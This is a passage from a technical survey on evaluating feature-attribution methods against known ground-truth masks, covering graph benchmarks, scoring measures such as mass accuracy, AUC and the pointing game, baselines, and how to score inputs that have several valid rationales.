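*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) identified several conditions under which comparing with the planted motif is unfair. Chaszczewicz summarises them, and later studies provide examples.

**A class predicted by default.** A network can detect evidence for only one class and predict the other when that evidence is absent. *DT+GNN* (2022) reports that its graph network, built from human-readable decision trees, did this on a task with houses and cycles. The network learned to recognize only houses and treated cycles as "not houses". Its explanations for houses were correct, but those for cycles did not match the cycle. No method could have identified the cycle by describing this network faithfully, because the network does not detect cycles. In BA2grid, the default class has no motif to mark.

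If part of a motif is enough for the prediction, the rest is redundant and an attribution need not mark it. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a node belongs to a cycle attached to a tree. *DT+GNN* solved it by checking whether a node's neighbours have exactly two edges each, so the parts of the cycle further away did not affect its prediction.

Faber and colleagues also describe overdetermination in graphs, where two motifs are each sufficient for a prediction, so removing only one leaves it unchanged. The HouseColors dataset allows this because class 1 requires at least one green house and a graph can contain several.

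In many motif datasets, a method can find the right nodes without examining the neural network. *Distill n' Explain* (2023) used six motif benchmarks to test a baseline that ranks nodes only by their connections. The baseline reached 90.4% accuracy on grids attached to trees and 99.9% on grids attached to random graphs, and it would have ranked first among the methods tested on one common type of neural network. A high score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method describes the model.

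A network that performs poorly may not have learned the intended rationale. Even if a network is accurate, its architecture may force it to process nodes outside the motif, and a correct attribution will then include them. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) compared several architectures and found that the quality of explanations varied with the architecture and the class. On a benchmark with house motifs, one of the better combinations of network and method explained two of the three node roles in the house well, but scored only about 0.5 for the third. If the network predicted that role by default, no method could have done much better.

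*GNNInterpreter* (2022) avoids these comparisons. It generates a typical graph for each class and checks that the network gives this graph a high score for the class. This check works for descriptions of a class, but an attribution for a single input still needs something to compare it with.

Another option is to plant a second cue. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) introduces MixMotif, in which a parameter controls how strongly the type of base graph is associated with the motif. At zero, the base graph does not help predict the class. As the association gets stronger, a network can learn to use the base graph, and a good method should show this. PGExplainer, which trains a second network to select edges, produced almost the same explanations for the biased network as for the clean one and still highlighted the motifs. The exact rationale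 of the biased network is unknown, so the test shows only whether an explanation changes with the model, much like Yang and Kim's comparisons.

#### Three replacement benchmarks

Faber and colleagues proposed three new benchmarks that were meant to avoid these pitfalls:

- Infection: some nodes are infected, and the label of every other node is its distance from the nearest infected one. The mask marks the shortest path between them.
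- Community: the network has to assign each node to one of several densely connected groups. The relevant evidence comes from other members of the same group.
- Negative evidence: the label depends on which of two colours is more common among a node's neighbours. Neighbours of one colour are evidence for the label and those of the other are evidence against it.

According to *GraphFramEx* (2022), the methods tested were gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, which fits a probabilistic model to the network's responses. Chaszczewicz reports that the two methods made for graphs did not perform well and that the gradient-based methods had mixed results. No method mastered all three benchmarks.

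The benchmarks differ in how well they meet the single-rationale condition. In Infection, a node with two equally short paths to infected nodes is overdetermined, so *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, explains only nodes with a unique path. Even a unique path is not quite the whole rationale, because a path of three edges shows only that an infected node is at most three steps away. The label "three" also requires that no shorter path exists, and a method that scores only existing edges cannot give credit to missing edges.

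In the negative-evidence benchmark, most nodes probably have many rationales. Suppose a node has ten coloured neighbours, seven red and three blue. Any six of the red ones guarantee a red majority, so there are seven minimal sufficient sets. This does little harm if the score depends on the direction of the evidence, because all seven red neighbours should then get positive attribution and all three blue ones negative.

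GNNExplainer cannot meet this standard. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* proves that GNNExplainer gives evidence against the predicted class a score of zero, the same as irrelevant edges. With two classes, a user can still obtain both kinds of evidence by running GNNExplainer again for the other class. The second run keeps the evidence against the original prediction and removes the evidence for it. The failure therefore comes from what GNNExplainer is designed to show.

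Trivial explanations also remain a problem because they can score highly. The connection-based baseline in *Distill n' Explain* scored 93.0% on Community and 99.6% on the negative-evidence benchmark. It ignores the colours, so it cannot distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. Its score on the negative-evidence benchmark suggests that a method can do well on this accuracy measure without making that distinction.

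#### The ShapeGGen generator

ShapeGGen, introduced by Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, is a program designed to avoid redundant rationales, weak models and trivial explanations. It builds one large graph as follows:

1. It creates many small subgraphs, each starting from a motif such as a house.
2. It adds nodes to each subgraph, with new nodes more likely to connect to those that already have many edges.
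3. It connects the subgraphs so that every node has at least one motif, and at most K, in its immediate neighbourhood. A motif counts if at least one of its nodes is a neighbour.
4. It labels each node with the number of motifs in its neighbourhood, minus one.
5. It gives each node some features that depend on its label and others that are random.

The standard version has 1,200 subgraphs with about 11 nodes each and a K of 2. Separate masks mark the relevant nodes, edges and node features.

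Counting motifs makes one common shortcut less useful, because every node is near a motif and the presence of one doesn't determine the label. Other second rationales remain. With K = 2, a network can check for a second motif and otherwise predict "one motif". The label is also overdetermined when a node has two or more neighbours in the same house, as every node inside a house does, because any one of those neighbours is enough for the house to count.

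In the standard version, 4 of the 11 node features depend on the label, so a network can predict the label partly from them without counting motifs. The generator has a setting for how clearly these features separate the classes, and raising it makes them a stronger alternative to the motifs. Separate masks for nodes and features do not solve this, because they do not show how much the network relies on each.

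The node mask may also be too large. The label depends only on motifs that touch a node's immediate neighbourhood, but the published definition marks every motif node within as many steps of the node as the network has layers (three in the standard version). Read literally, this definition includes nodes in motifs that do not affect the label.

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight methods. SubgraphX, which searches for important connected subgraphs, did best on average, and its agreement with the masks was 146% higher than that of the other methods. It also did best on a second measure, which keeps only the top-ranked part of the input and checks how much the network's output changes. This measure does not use the masks, so SubgraphX's lead probably does not come only from errors in them. However, Chaszczewicz notes that gradient-based methods did better than SubgraphX on three real-world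 datasets that Agarwal and colleagues had modified to have unique explanations.

For node features, even the best method was only 0.001 better than random scores on the second measure. The networks may have relied almost entirely on the motifs, or the measure may not be sensitive enough to detect their use of features. Shuffling the features among the nodes and measuring accuracy again would help show which. If accuracy stayed the same, the motifs would be enough for the networks' predictions. If it fell, a mask of the motifs alone would leave out part of what the networks use.

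## Measuring how well an attribution matches the known rationale

Even when the mask is correct, a test's result depends on the formula used to compare the attribution with the mask. When Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested six methods on silhouettes of birds, LIME ranked last on one measure and first on another.

### Measures for a yes-or-no mask

Let a_j be the attribution of feature j, M the mask and k the number of features in the mask. Assume for now that no attribution is negative. The common measures are:

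- Mass accuracy: the sum of a_j over the features in M, divided by the sum over all features.
- Rank accuracy: |T ∩ M| / k, where T is the set of the k highest-scoring features.
- Exact top-k match: 1 if T = M, and 0 otherwise.
- Pointing game: a hit if the highest-scoring feature is in M. The score for a dataset is the share of hits.
- Intersection over union (IoU): |S ∩ M| / |S ∪ M|, where S is the set of features that score at least a chosen threshold.
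- Area under the ROC curve (AUC): the probability that a random feature from the mask scores higher than a random feature outside it, with a tie counting as half.
- Average precision: for each feature in the mask, take all the features that score at least as high and compute the share of them that are in the mask. Then average these shares.

Arras and colleagues introduced mass accuracy and rank accuracy under these names, but adding up attribution on the known features is common. DFKI's catalogue lists twelve works that do so, often with some normalisation.

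Suppose an input has ten features, the mask is {1, 2}, and the attributions are 0.40, 0.05, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. They add up to 1, so mass accuracy is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. The two highest-scoring features are 1 and 3, so rank accuracy is 0.5 and there is no exact match. Feature 1 has the highest score and is in the mask, which counts as a hit in the pointing game. A threshold of 0.15 also selects features 1 and 3. One feature is both selected and in the mask, and three are selected or in the mask, so IoU is 1/3. For AUC, there are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of a feature inside the mask and one outside it. Feature 1 scores higher in all eight of its pairs. Feature 2 scores higher in four, ties with feature 6 and scores lower in three. A tie counts as half, so AUC is (8 + 4.5)/16 ≈ 0.78.

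The table compares this attribution with a uniform one and with one that assigns all attribution to feature 1. When features tie in the ranking, the table shows the expected result of breaking the tie at random.

| Measure | Example | Uniform | All on feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Exact top-k match | 0 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
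| Pointing game | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| IoU at threshold 0.15 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Average precision | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Giving all the attribution to feature 1 produces a perfect mass accuracy but a lower AUC than the example, because AUC penalises the omission of feature 2. Whether an omission should be penalised depends on the mask. In the number sequences that an LSTM must add, both planted steps must matter, so leaving one out is an error. But a mask of a whole shape may contain many pixels that the network does not need. Arras and colleagues criticise IoU because it favours maps that cover the whole object, and *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) included mass accuracy for the same reason. However, mass accuracy also gives a perfect score to a map that highlights only one correct pixel, as Fresz, Loercher and Huber point out in *Classification Metrics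 for Image Explanations*.

AUC can be misleadingly high when the mask is small. Suppose a mask covers 100 of 10,000 pixels, and 500 background pixels score higher than every mask pixel. The other 9,400 background pixels score lower than every mask pixel, so AUC is 9,400/9,900 ≈ 0.95. But rank accuracy is 0, and average precision is only 0.09. Baer and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision, because their planted patterns are sparse.

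*WOMBAT* (2026), which tests attribution methods on graphs, points out that an AUC of 1 guarantees a threshold that separates the mask from the rest, but not a wide margin between them. In the ten-feature input, scores of 0.104 for each feature inside the mask and 0.099 for each feature outside it give an AUC of 1 but a mass accuracy of 0.21. On real data, users would not know where to put the threshold because the mask is unknown.

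The pointing game scores only the highest point of an attribution map. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) used it to compare two versions of a method on photographs with annotated objects. The contrastive version, which subtracts the evidence for other classes, scored 85.1%, and the plain version scored 79.3%. But when the task was to draw a box around the main object in a different set of photographs, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% and the plain version on 38.7%. A map that highlights an object's most distinctive part would produce this pattern.

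### Ground truth with exact values

Some label rules give a value g_j for each feature instead of a yes-or-no mask. If the attributions a_j and the true values g_j each add up to 1, their overlap is the sum of min(a_j, g_j). Other measures of agreement are cosine similarity, rank correlation and the mean absolute difference.

The earth mover's distance accounts for how far misplaced attribution is from where it should be. It is the smallest total of amount moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. *XAI-TRIS* divides it by the largest possible distance and subtracts the result from 1. If the ten features are consecutive time steps and the two in the mask should each get 0.5, the distance is 1.60 and the score is 1 − 1.60/9 = 0.82. A uniform attribution gets 0.56, so an attribution that doesn't distinguish between features can still get a score that looks respectable.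 The measure makes sense for pixels and time steps, but the columns of a table usually have no distance between them.

All these measures except rank correlation need exact values, which a mask doesn't provide. Rank correlation needs only an order within the mask, but a mask doesn't provide that either. For the AND model with unequal coefficients, the Shapley values (0.5 and 0.5) and integrated gradients (0.67 and 0.33) are equally correct, and both have a mass accuracy of 1. But the overlap with equal shares is 1 for the Shapley values and 0.83 for integrated gradients.

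Baer's *xaitimesynth* package can also compute the mean absolute error between an attribution and a mask of ones and zeros. For the ten-feature example, this error is 0.21. An attribution of zero for every feature has an error of 0.20, so it would count as better.

Rank accuracy can also be used with a graded ground truth, by comparing the k highest-scoring features with the k that have the highest true values. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) calls this agreement with a reference ranking, to distinguish it from recall of a known set. The choice of measure can change which method scores best. On Katakam's linear task, AGOP-IxG had the highest rank correlation, but LIME was better at finding the top features.

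The choice of measure also affects conclusions about tests that need no known rationale. Domeniconi and colleagues judged such tests by their agreement with the cosine similarity between attribution and mask. Their own score, ARCC, agreed best, ahead of ROAD, which depends only on the order of the pixels. When they used the *FunnyBirds* score as the reference instead, the two were about equal. Cosine similarity and ARCC both depend on the size of the attributions, which may explain ARCC's lead in the first comparison.

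### Choices that change a ranking

Attributions can be negative, and mass accuracy depends on how negative scores are counted. If feature 3 in the example scores −0.20 instead of 0.20, mass accuracy is 0.45 with absolute values, 0.56 if only positive scores count, and 0.75 if positive and negative scores cancel in the total. Absolute values are appropriate for testing whether a method assigns influence to irrelevant features, and positive scores for locating the evidence for a class. Cancellation is hard to defend because it hides errors of opposite sign outside the mask. Some designs require signed attributions. In one described by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the label indicates whether a circle is larger than a square, and the two shapes should get attributions of opposite sign.

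Squaring the scores raises mass accuracy in the example from 0.45 to 0.71 without changing the order of the features. Arras and colleagues had to combine three colour channels into one score per pixel. They tried ten ways of doing this and reported the best result for each method. For mass accuracy, the best way was usually to add up the squares of the channel scores. Grad-CAM's maps have only one channel and did not need combining, which may have widened the gap between its mass accuracy of 9% and the other methods' scores. Grad-CAM also did poorly on rank accuracy, so squaring does not fully explain its poor results.

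Suppressing weak scores has a similar effect. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* to make one of their maps easier to read. Mass accuracy rose from 0.278 to 0.476, while average precision fell from 0.486 to 0.434.

Mass accuracy is also more sensitive to outliers than rank accuracy. Raising feature 3 from 0.20 to 2.00 reduces mass accuracy from 0.45 to 0.16 but leaves rank accuracy at 0.5. Arras and colleagues accordingly found that mass accuracy varied more from image to image.

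Smoothing can hide an attribution's failure to pick out a relevant feature. If the ten features are time steps, averaging each score with its immediate neighbours makes features 1 and 2 the two highest. Rank accuracy rises from 0.5 to 1 and AUC from 0.78 to 1, although feature 2 scores highly only because it is next to feature 1. Mass accuracy hardly changes. Some smoothing may be unavoidable. For example, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) produces yes-or-no maps, which have no highest point, so it sums several and blurs the result before applying the pointing game.

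Scores for masks of different sizes are not directly comparable. A mass accuracy of 0.45 is 2.25 times the chance level if the mask covers a fifth of the input, but below chance if it covers half. One remedy is to compute (score − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 0.31 in the first case and −0.10 in the second.

When the ground truth refers to parts, such as a beak or a wing, each part's pixel scores have to be combined into one score. Suppose a beak has 100 pixels that score 0.004 each, and a wing has 1,000 pixels that score 0.0006 each. The wing ranks first by the sum (0.6 against 0.4), but the beak ranks first by the mean. If the ground truth is the effect of removing a whole part, the sum is the better match for methods whose scores add up to a change in output, such as integrated gradients.

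A method may return an empty map. In one test by Kuturin and colleagues, RISE had positive scores for only 5 of the 200 photographs, so its pointing score of 0.80 is based on only those five. Arras and colleagues left out images for which Grad-CAM's map was zero everywhere. Reporting the number of empty maps, and the average score with these counted as zero, prevents a method's score from rising because its maps for difficult inputs were empty and left out.

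### Negative attribution in mosaics

To extend the Focus score to negative attribution, Fresz and colleagues sort all the attribution in a mosaic into four totals. Positive attribution counts as true positive (tp) on photographs of the target class and false positive (fp) on the others. The size of the negative attribution counts as false negative (fn) on the target photographs and true negative (tn) on the others. The usual measures for classifiers follow:

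- Precision = tp/(tp + fp), which is the Focus score
- Sensitivity = tp/(tp + fn)
- Specificity = tn/(tn + fp)
- Accuracy = (tp + tn)/(tp + tn + fp + fn)
- F1 = 2tp/(2tp + fp + fn)

For example, if tp = 6, fn = 2, fp = 3 and tn = 1, precision is 0.67 and specificity is 0.25. Negative attribution on the other photographs raises specificity, but it is correct only if the network treats those photographs as evidence against the target class. If the network ignores them, their correct attribution is zero and specificity is undefined.

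Fresz and colleagues also tested whether the measures are reliable. They treated each mosaic as a rater that ranks the attribution methods and measured the agreement between mosaics with Krippendorff's alpha. A value of 1 means all mosaics give the same ranking, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 and the four methods that produce negative scores: integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, SHAP and B-cos, a type of network with built-in explanations.

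| Mosaics | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Two similar dog breeds | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

They regard the generally higher agreement for the new measures as an advantage, but the near-perfect agreement on the dog mosaics probably reflects each method's balance of positive and negative attribution rather than its ability to find the right dog. If a method cannot tell the breeds apart and spreads its attribution evenly, with a share p of it positive, its precision is 0.5, its sensitivity is p and its specificity is 1 − p, whatever the mosaic contains. B-cos produces almost no negative attribution, so it would always rank high on sensitivity and low on specificity.

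A second test measured whether different methods score poorly on the same mosaics. For cats and cars, the rank correlations between methods were mostly close to zero and never above about 0.54. The measures also ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on all of them. Fresz and colleagues recommend using several measures together.

### Baselines

A score means little unless it is compared with the scores of maps that use no information about the trained model. Every test should include random attribution, an edge detector, a map that highlights the centre, and the same attribution method applied to an untrained copy of the model. The random map should be smoothed and aggregated in the same way as the attribution maps being tested.

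*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* reports that always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% in the pointing game on one set of photographs, higher than layer-wise relevance propagation scored on one of the networks (68.1%). On a second set, with smaller and more numerous objects, pointing at the centre scored 27.7%. Planting objects at random positions weakens this baseline but doesn't remove it, because a large object often still covers the centre.

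Kuturin and colleagues included three of these baselines when they tested a detector of AI-generated images on 200 photographs, each with one AI-edited region. The mask marks the region that the editing tool was instructed to change. Their own method, the region ensemble, combines three maps based on image segments.

| Map | Pointing game | Average precision | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.075 | 0.170 | 0.168 |
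| Centre | 0.560 | 0.462 | 0.216 |
| Edge detector | 0.650 | 0.380 | 0.252 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.180 | 0.207 |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.256 | 0.287 |
| Region ensemble | 0.440 | 0.466 | 0.226 |

A different method scores best on each measure, and the edge detector scores best on the pointing game. The region ensemble's average precision is well above the random map's but only slightly above the centre map's. The model being explained recognised only 75 of the 200 photographs as edited, so the real attribution methods may have scored low partly because the model was not using the edited region.

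Edge detectors also do well on synthetic data. In *XAI-TRIS*, networks had to tell apart two four-block shapes on a noisy background. When the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was smooth, a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness, outperformed nearly all of the sixteen attribution methods. The shapes had to be very visible for the networks to learn this task, and this also made the shapes easy for the filter to find.

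Testing an attribution method on an untrained model shows how much of its score comes from the image and the network's architecture. Arras and colleagues describe an established check that randomises a network's weights and measures how much the maps change, which they consider useful but not a direct test of an explanation's quality. With a planted feature, a researcher can also score the untrained model's maps against the mask. If they score about as well as the trained model's, the score is poor evidence that the method reveals what the model learned. The maps may still be accurate, since an untrained network's output can also depend strongly on a bright shape.

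A related control is to train the model on data without the planted feature. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using images with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. They divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test images, even for networks trained without it. The watermark's presence in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether it had been linked to the class during training explained at most 3%.

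Some of that attribution may be correct, because networks trained without watermarks did respond to them. Their AUC for classifying cats and dogs fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks were added to half of the test images. But the AUC of networks trained with the misleading watermark fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. These networks clearly relied on it more, yet the attributions differed little between the two groups.

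## Scoring fairly when an input has several rationales

Mass accuracy and similar measures compare an attribution with one mask, but an input that fails the uniqueness test has several valid masks. Suppose the label is 1 if features 1 and 2 are both on or features 3 and 4 are both on. In the ten-feature input, all four are on, so either pair, {1, 2} or {3, 4}, is enough to determine the label. The attributions are again 0.40, 0.05, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01.

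| Mask | Mass accuracy | Uniform attribution | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.45 | 0.20 | How much attribution falls on the first pair? |
| {3, 4} | 0.30 | 0.20 | How much falls on the second pair? |
| The better of the two | 0.45 | 0.20 | How well does the attribution fit the pair it fits best? |
| Union, {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.75 | 0.40 | How much falls on features that belong to any rationale? |

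If the model uses only features 1 and 2, the right score is 0.45. If it uses both pairs, the right score is 0.75. Correcting for chance gives 0.31 for the first pair, 0.13 for the second and 0.58 for the union.

A researcher can respond to an ambiguous input in five ways:

| Response | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the input | One correct mask for every scored input | Evidence about how methods handle several rationales |
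| Redesign the data | One correct mask, and inputs that reveal which cue a model uses | The use of existing models, which need retraining |
| Accept the best match | Credit for methods that return one rationale | The ability to notice that a method chose the wrong one |
| Score against the union | Credit for methods that return every cause | The distinction between rationales the model uses and ones it ignores |
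| Grade by responsibility | Differences in importance between features | Fairness to methods that define importance differently |

### Dropping ambiguous inputs

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* scores only those nodes of the Infection benchmark that have a unique shortest path from an infected node. Its test graph has 1,000 nodes, of which 50 are infected, and the network classified all of them correctly. An exact search for the most relevant path through the network recovered 99.07% of the unique paths, while an earlier approximate search recovered 91.12%.

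This filter leaves long paths underrepresented, and those give a search more chances to take a wrong turn. The graph generator creates each possible edge with probability 0.004, so a node has about four incoming edges. If we treat the surroundings of a node as a tree, a unique shortest path exists for about 90% of nodes at distance one, 63% at distance two and 26% at distance three. Reporting the results separately for each distance would show whether this imbalance matters.

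Other datasets would lose far more rows. A dataset labeled by a long AND would lose almost all of them, and a table with a copied column would lose every row.

### Pulling redundant cues apart

When redundant cues affect the whole dataset, its maker has to generate inputs in which they disagree. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied how often this happens. They filled handwritten digits with textures and set the probability p that the texture matches the digit. With K classes, the texture then carries this much information about the digit:

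I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ [(1 − p)/(K − 1)]

This is zero at p = 1/K, which is 10% for ten digits. Park and colleagues trained simple classifiers on ten fixed image representations, including raw pixels and the features of pretrained networks. They then tested the classifiers on images whose shape and texture indicated different digits.

| Texture matches digit in training | Accuracy at the same match rate | Conflicting images: prediction follows shape | Conflicting images: prediction follows texture |
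|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 59% | 5% |
| 50% | 86% | 51% | 17% |
| 75% | 91% | 38% | 31% |
| 100% | 99% | 0.5% | 98% |

When the texture matches the digit in 75% of images, it is sometimes wrong, so the shape is the only rationale. But the texture still carries 1.7 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit, and the classifiers predicted the digit it indicated on nearly a third of the images where texture and shape conflicted. The safest choice is to make the texture match no more often than chance. This makes the task harder, so the shape has to be easy to learn, because an accuracy of 62% would be too low to establish what a model relies on.

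Later training can undo the separation. Park and colleagues trained networks on small photographs with texture overlays that matched the class at chance level. When the texture and the photograph indicated different classes, these networks classified 7% of images by texture. That share rose to 83% after one more pass through training data with a highly predictive texture, and to 100% after 48 passes.

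Changing the label rule can also remove overdetermination, but the new rule needs checking too, because it can give other inputs several rationales. If an XOR replaces the OR between the two pairs, the input with all four features on has a single rationale, {1, 2, 3, 4}. But if features 1 and 2 are off and features 3 and 4 are on, either zero alone is enough to turn the first pair off, so {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4} are both rationales.

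### Accepting the best match

In the study that introduced ShapeGGen, Agarwal and colleagues give an example of several rationales from MUTAG, a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations. A carbon ring with an NH₂ group and one with an NO₂ group are both valid reasons to classify a molecule as mutagenic. They therefore compare the selected part S of a graph with every valid mask M and keep the highest intersection over union:

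score = max over M of |S ∩ M| / |S ∪ M|

This is fair if the model responds to all the rationales and the method is meant to return only one. In the ten-feature example, a method that returns {3, 4} has found a correct answer and should not lose points for leaving out {1, 2}.

Best-match scoring is wrong when the model uses only one of two redundant cues. Suppose the two pairs of features always agree in the data and the model uses only features 3 and 4. The table gives the mass accuracy of three attributions in this case.

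| Attribution | Best match | Union | Correct mask, {3, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on features 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All on features 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half on each pair | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under best match, an attribution that marks only features the model ignores gets a perfect score, higher than one that is half right. The original ten-feature attribution gets 0.45 under best match, but the correct score is 0.30. Agarwal and colleagues themselves warn that a trained network may use only one of the rationales or a different one.

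A model can rely on just one of several sufficient cues. When texture and shape each predicted the label perfectly, Park and colleagues' classifiers relied almost entirely on texture. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* finds that the amount of training data affects which cue a network uses, and that networks shift gradually from one cue to another. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared models that made identical predictions on 24 datasets. In 35% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP scores was below 0.5. The scores disagreed more between types of model, such as decision trees and linear models, than within one type.

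The researcher should test the model on inputs where the cues conflict to find out which cue it uses, then score the attribution method against that cue alone. This test is useful even if the training data contained no such inputs, although the model may then behave unpredictably on them.

Scoring against the best-matching rationale also raises the scores of random guesses. If a method picks two of the ten features at random, its expected intersection over union is 0.14 against {1, 2} alone but 0.25 against the better match of {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Inputs with more rationales have higher chance levels, so the random baseline should also be scored against the best match among each input's masks.

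### Scoring against the union

The union of the rationales suits a method meant to find every cause. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) shows how this task differs from finding a minimal explanation. The paper studies graph networks in which one part selects a subgraph and another predicts the label from that subgraph alone. It proves that, when such a network is perfectly accurate and makes yes-or-no selections, common training objectives favour the smallest subgraph that preserves the label.

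The paper's simplest example is a classifier that accepts any graph with at least one edge. In a triangle, each edge is enough for the label, so there are three minimal explanations. But removing any one edge does not change the label, because two others remain.

Azzolin and colleagues define the faithfulness of an explanation as the harmonic mean of its sufficiency and its necessity. Sufficiency is high if the label stays the same when the rest of the graph changes. Necessity is high if the label changes when the explanation changes. A single edge of the triangle has perfect sufficiency but zero necessity, so its faithfulness is zero, and only the whole triangle scores above zero.

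They proved that an explanation has perfect sufficiency exactly when it contains at least one minimal sufficient set, and some necessity exactly when it overlaps with all of them. The same reasoning applies to the ten-feature input:

| Features | Enough to determine the label? | Can changing them reverse the label? |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | Yes | No |
| {3, 4} | Yes | No |
| {1, 3} | No | Yes |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | Yes | Yes |

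Mass accuracy does not penalise omissions, so an attribution that marks only features 1 and 3 scores 1 against the union, even though these two features do not determine the label. An attribution that marks only features 1 and 2 also scores 1. Intersection over union gives both attributions 0.5, so it is the better measure for testing whether a method finds every cause.

The union can also become too large to be useful. In a graph with 100 edges, the one-edge classifier has 100 rationales, and their union is the whole graph, so every attribution to edges has a mass accuracy of 1. In another of Azzolin and colleagues' datasets, the label is whichever of two node colours is more common. They added to their networks a simple linear rule that counts the nodes of each colour, and this rule alone classified at least 99% of the test graphs correctly. For such a task, "more red nodes than blue" is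 a better explanation than any list of nodes.

### Grading features by responsibility

Tritscher and colleagues classify each input as either relevant or not. Under their definition, both inputs of (False OR False) are relevant, but neither input of (True OR True) is. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues proposed the degree of responsibility because of this difference.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduced this measure to describe causes that contribute to different degrees. The responsibility of a feature is

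r = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other features that have to change before the feature becomes decisive. Those other changes must not alter the result by themselves. A feature that cannot become decisive in this way has a responsibility of zero. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, a supporter's vote becomes decisive once five others have switched sides and the result is 6–5. Each supporter's responsibility is therefore 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, it is 1.

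In (True OR True), the left input becomes decisive once the right one is false, so k = 1 and both inputs have a responsibility of 1/2. In (True OR False), the true input is already decisive and gets 1. The false input gets 0, because the change needed to make it decisive would itself alter the result. In the ten-feature example, feature 1 becomes decisive once feature 3 or 4 is off. Features 1 to 4 therefore get 1/2 each, and the other six get 0.

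For formulas that use each variable only once, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues compute exact responsibilities in two passes. The first works up from the variables and counts the fewest changes that would reverse the result of each operation. The second works down and adds the changes needed elsewhere in the formula. In False AND (False AND False), reversing the bracket takes two changes, after which the variable outside it becomes decisive, so that variable has responsibility 1/3. A variable inside the bracket also becomes decisive after two changes, one to the variable outside and one to its neighbour, so it has responsibility 1/3 as well. If a variable appears more than once, they search the whole truth table.

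#### Other ways to grade

Responsibility is not the only way to combine several rationales into scores. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, use the example of a bank that approves a loan if any of these conditions holds:

- The applicant is over 20 and the loan is for education.
- The applicant's credit score is above 700.
- The applicant's bank balance is above 50,000.

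An applicant who meets every condition has three rationales: age together with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. Biradar and colleagues propose three scores for a feature. The first counts the rationales that contain the feature, and the second adds up 1/size over those rationales. The third, which they call the responsibility index, is 1/size of the smallest of those rationales. Despite its name, it differs from 1/(k + 1).

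| Score | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Bank balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rationales | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of 1/size | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Responsibility index | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shapley values, relative to an applicant who meets no condition | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The degree of responsibility is the same for all four features because each becomes decisive after two other features are changed. The Shapley values are higher for credit score and bank balance because either can secure the loan on its own. The table treats each feature as a yes-or-no condition. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* notes that responsibility needs an extended definition for features with more than two values.

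Degrees of responsibility also need not add up to 1. They add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 election. *AUDITA* (2026), which uses them to trace bad outcomes in systems of several AI agents, makes the same point.

Biradar and colleagues proved that feature scores cannot always sum to 1 and also meet three other reasonable requirements: features in symmetrical roles get equal scores, features outside every rationale get zero, and a feature's score depends only on the rationales that contain it and does not fall when more are added. For example, if {A} is the only rationale, every other feature gets zero, so A must score 1. If {B} is then added as a second rationale, A still scores 1 because the rationales containing it have not changed. By symmetry, B also scores 1, so the total is 2.

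#### Results on random formulas

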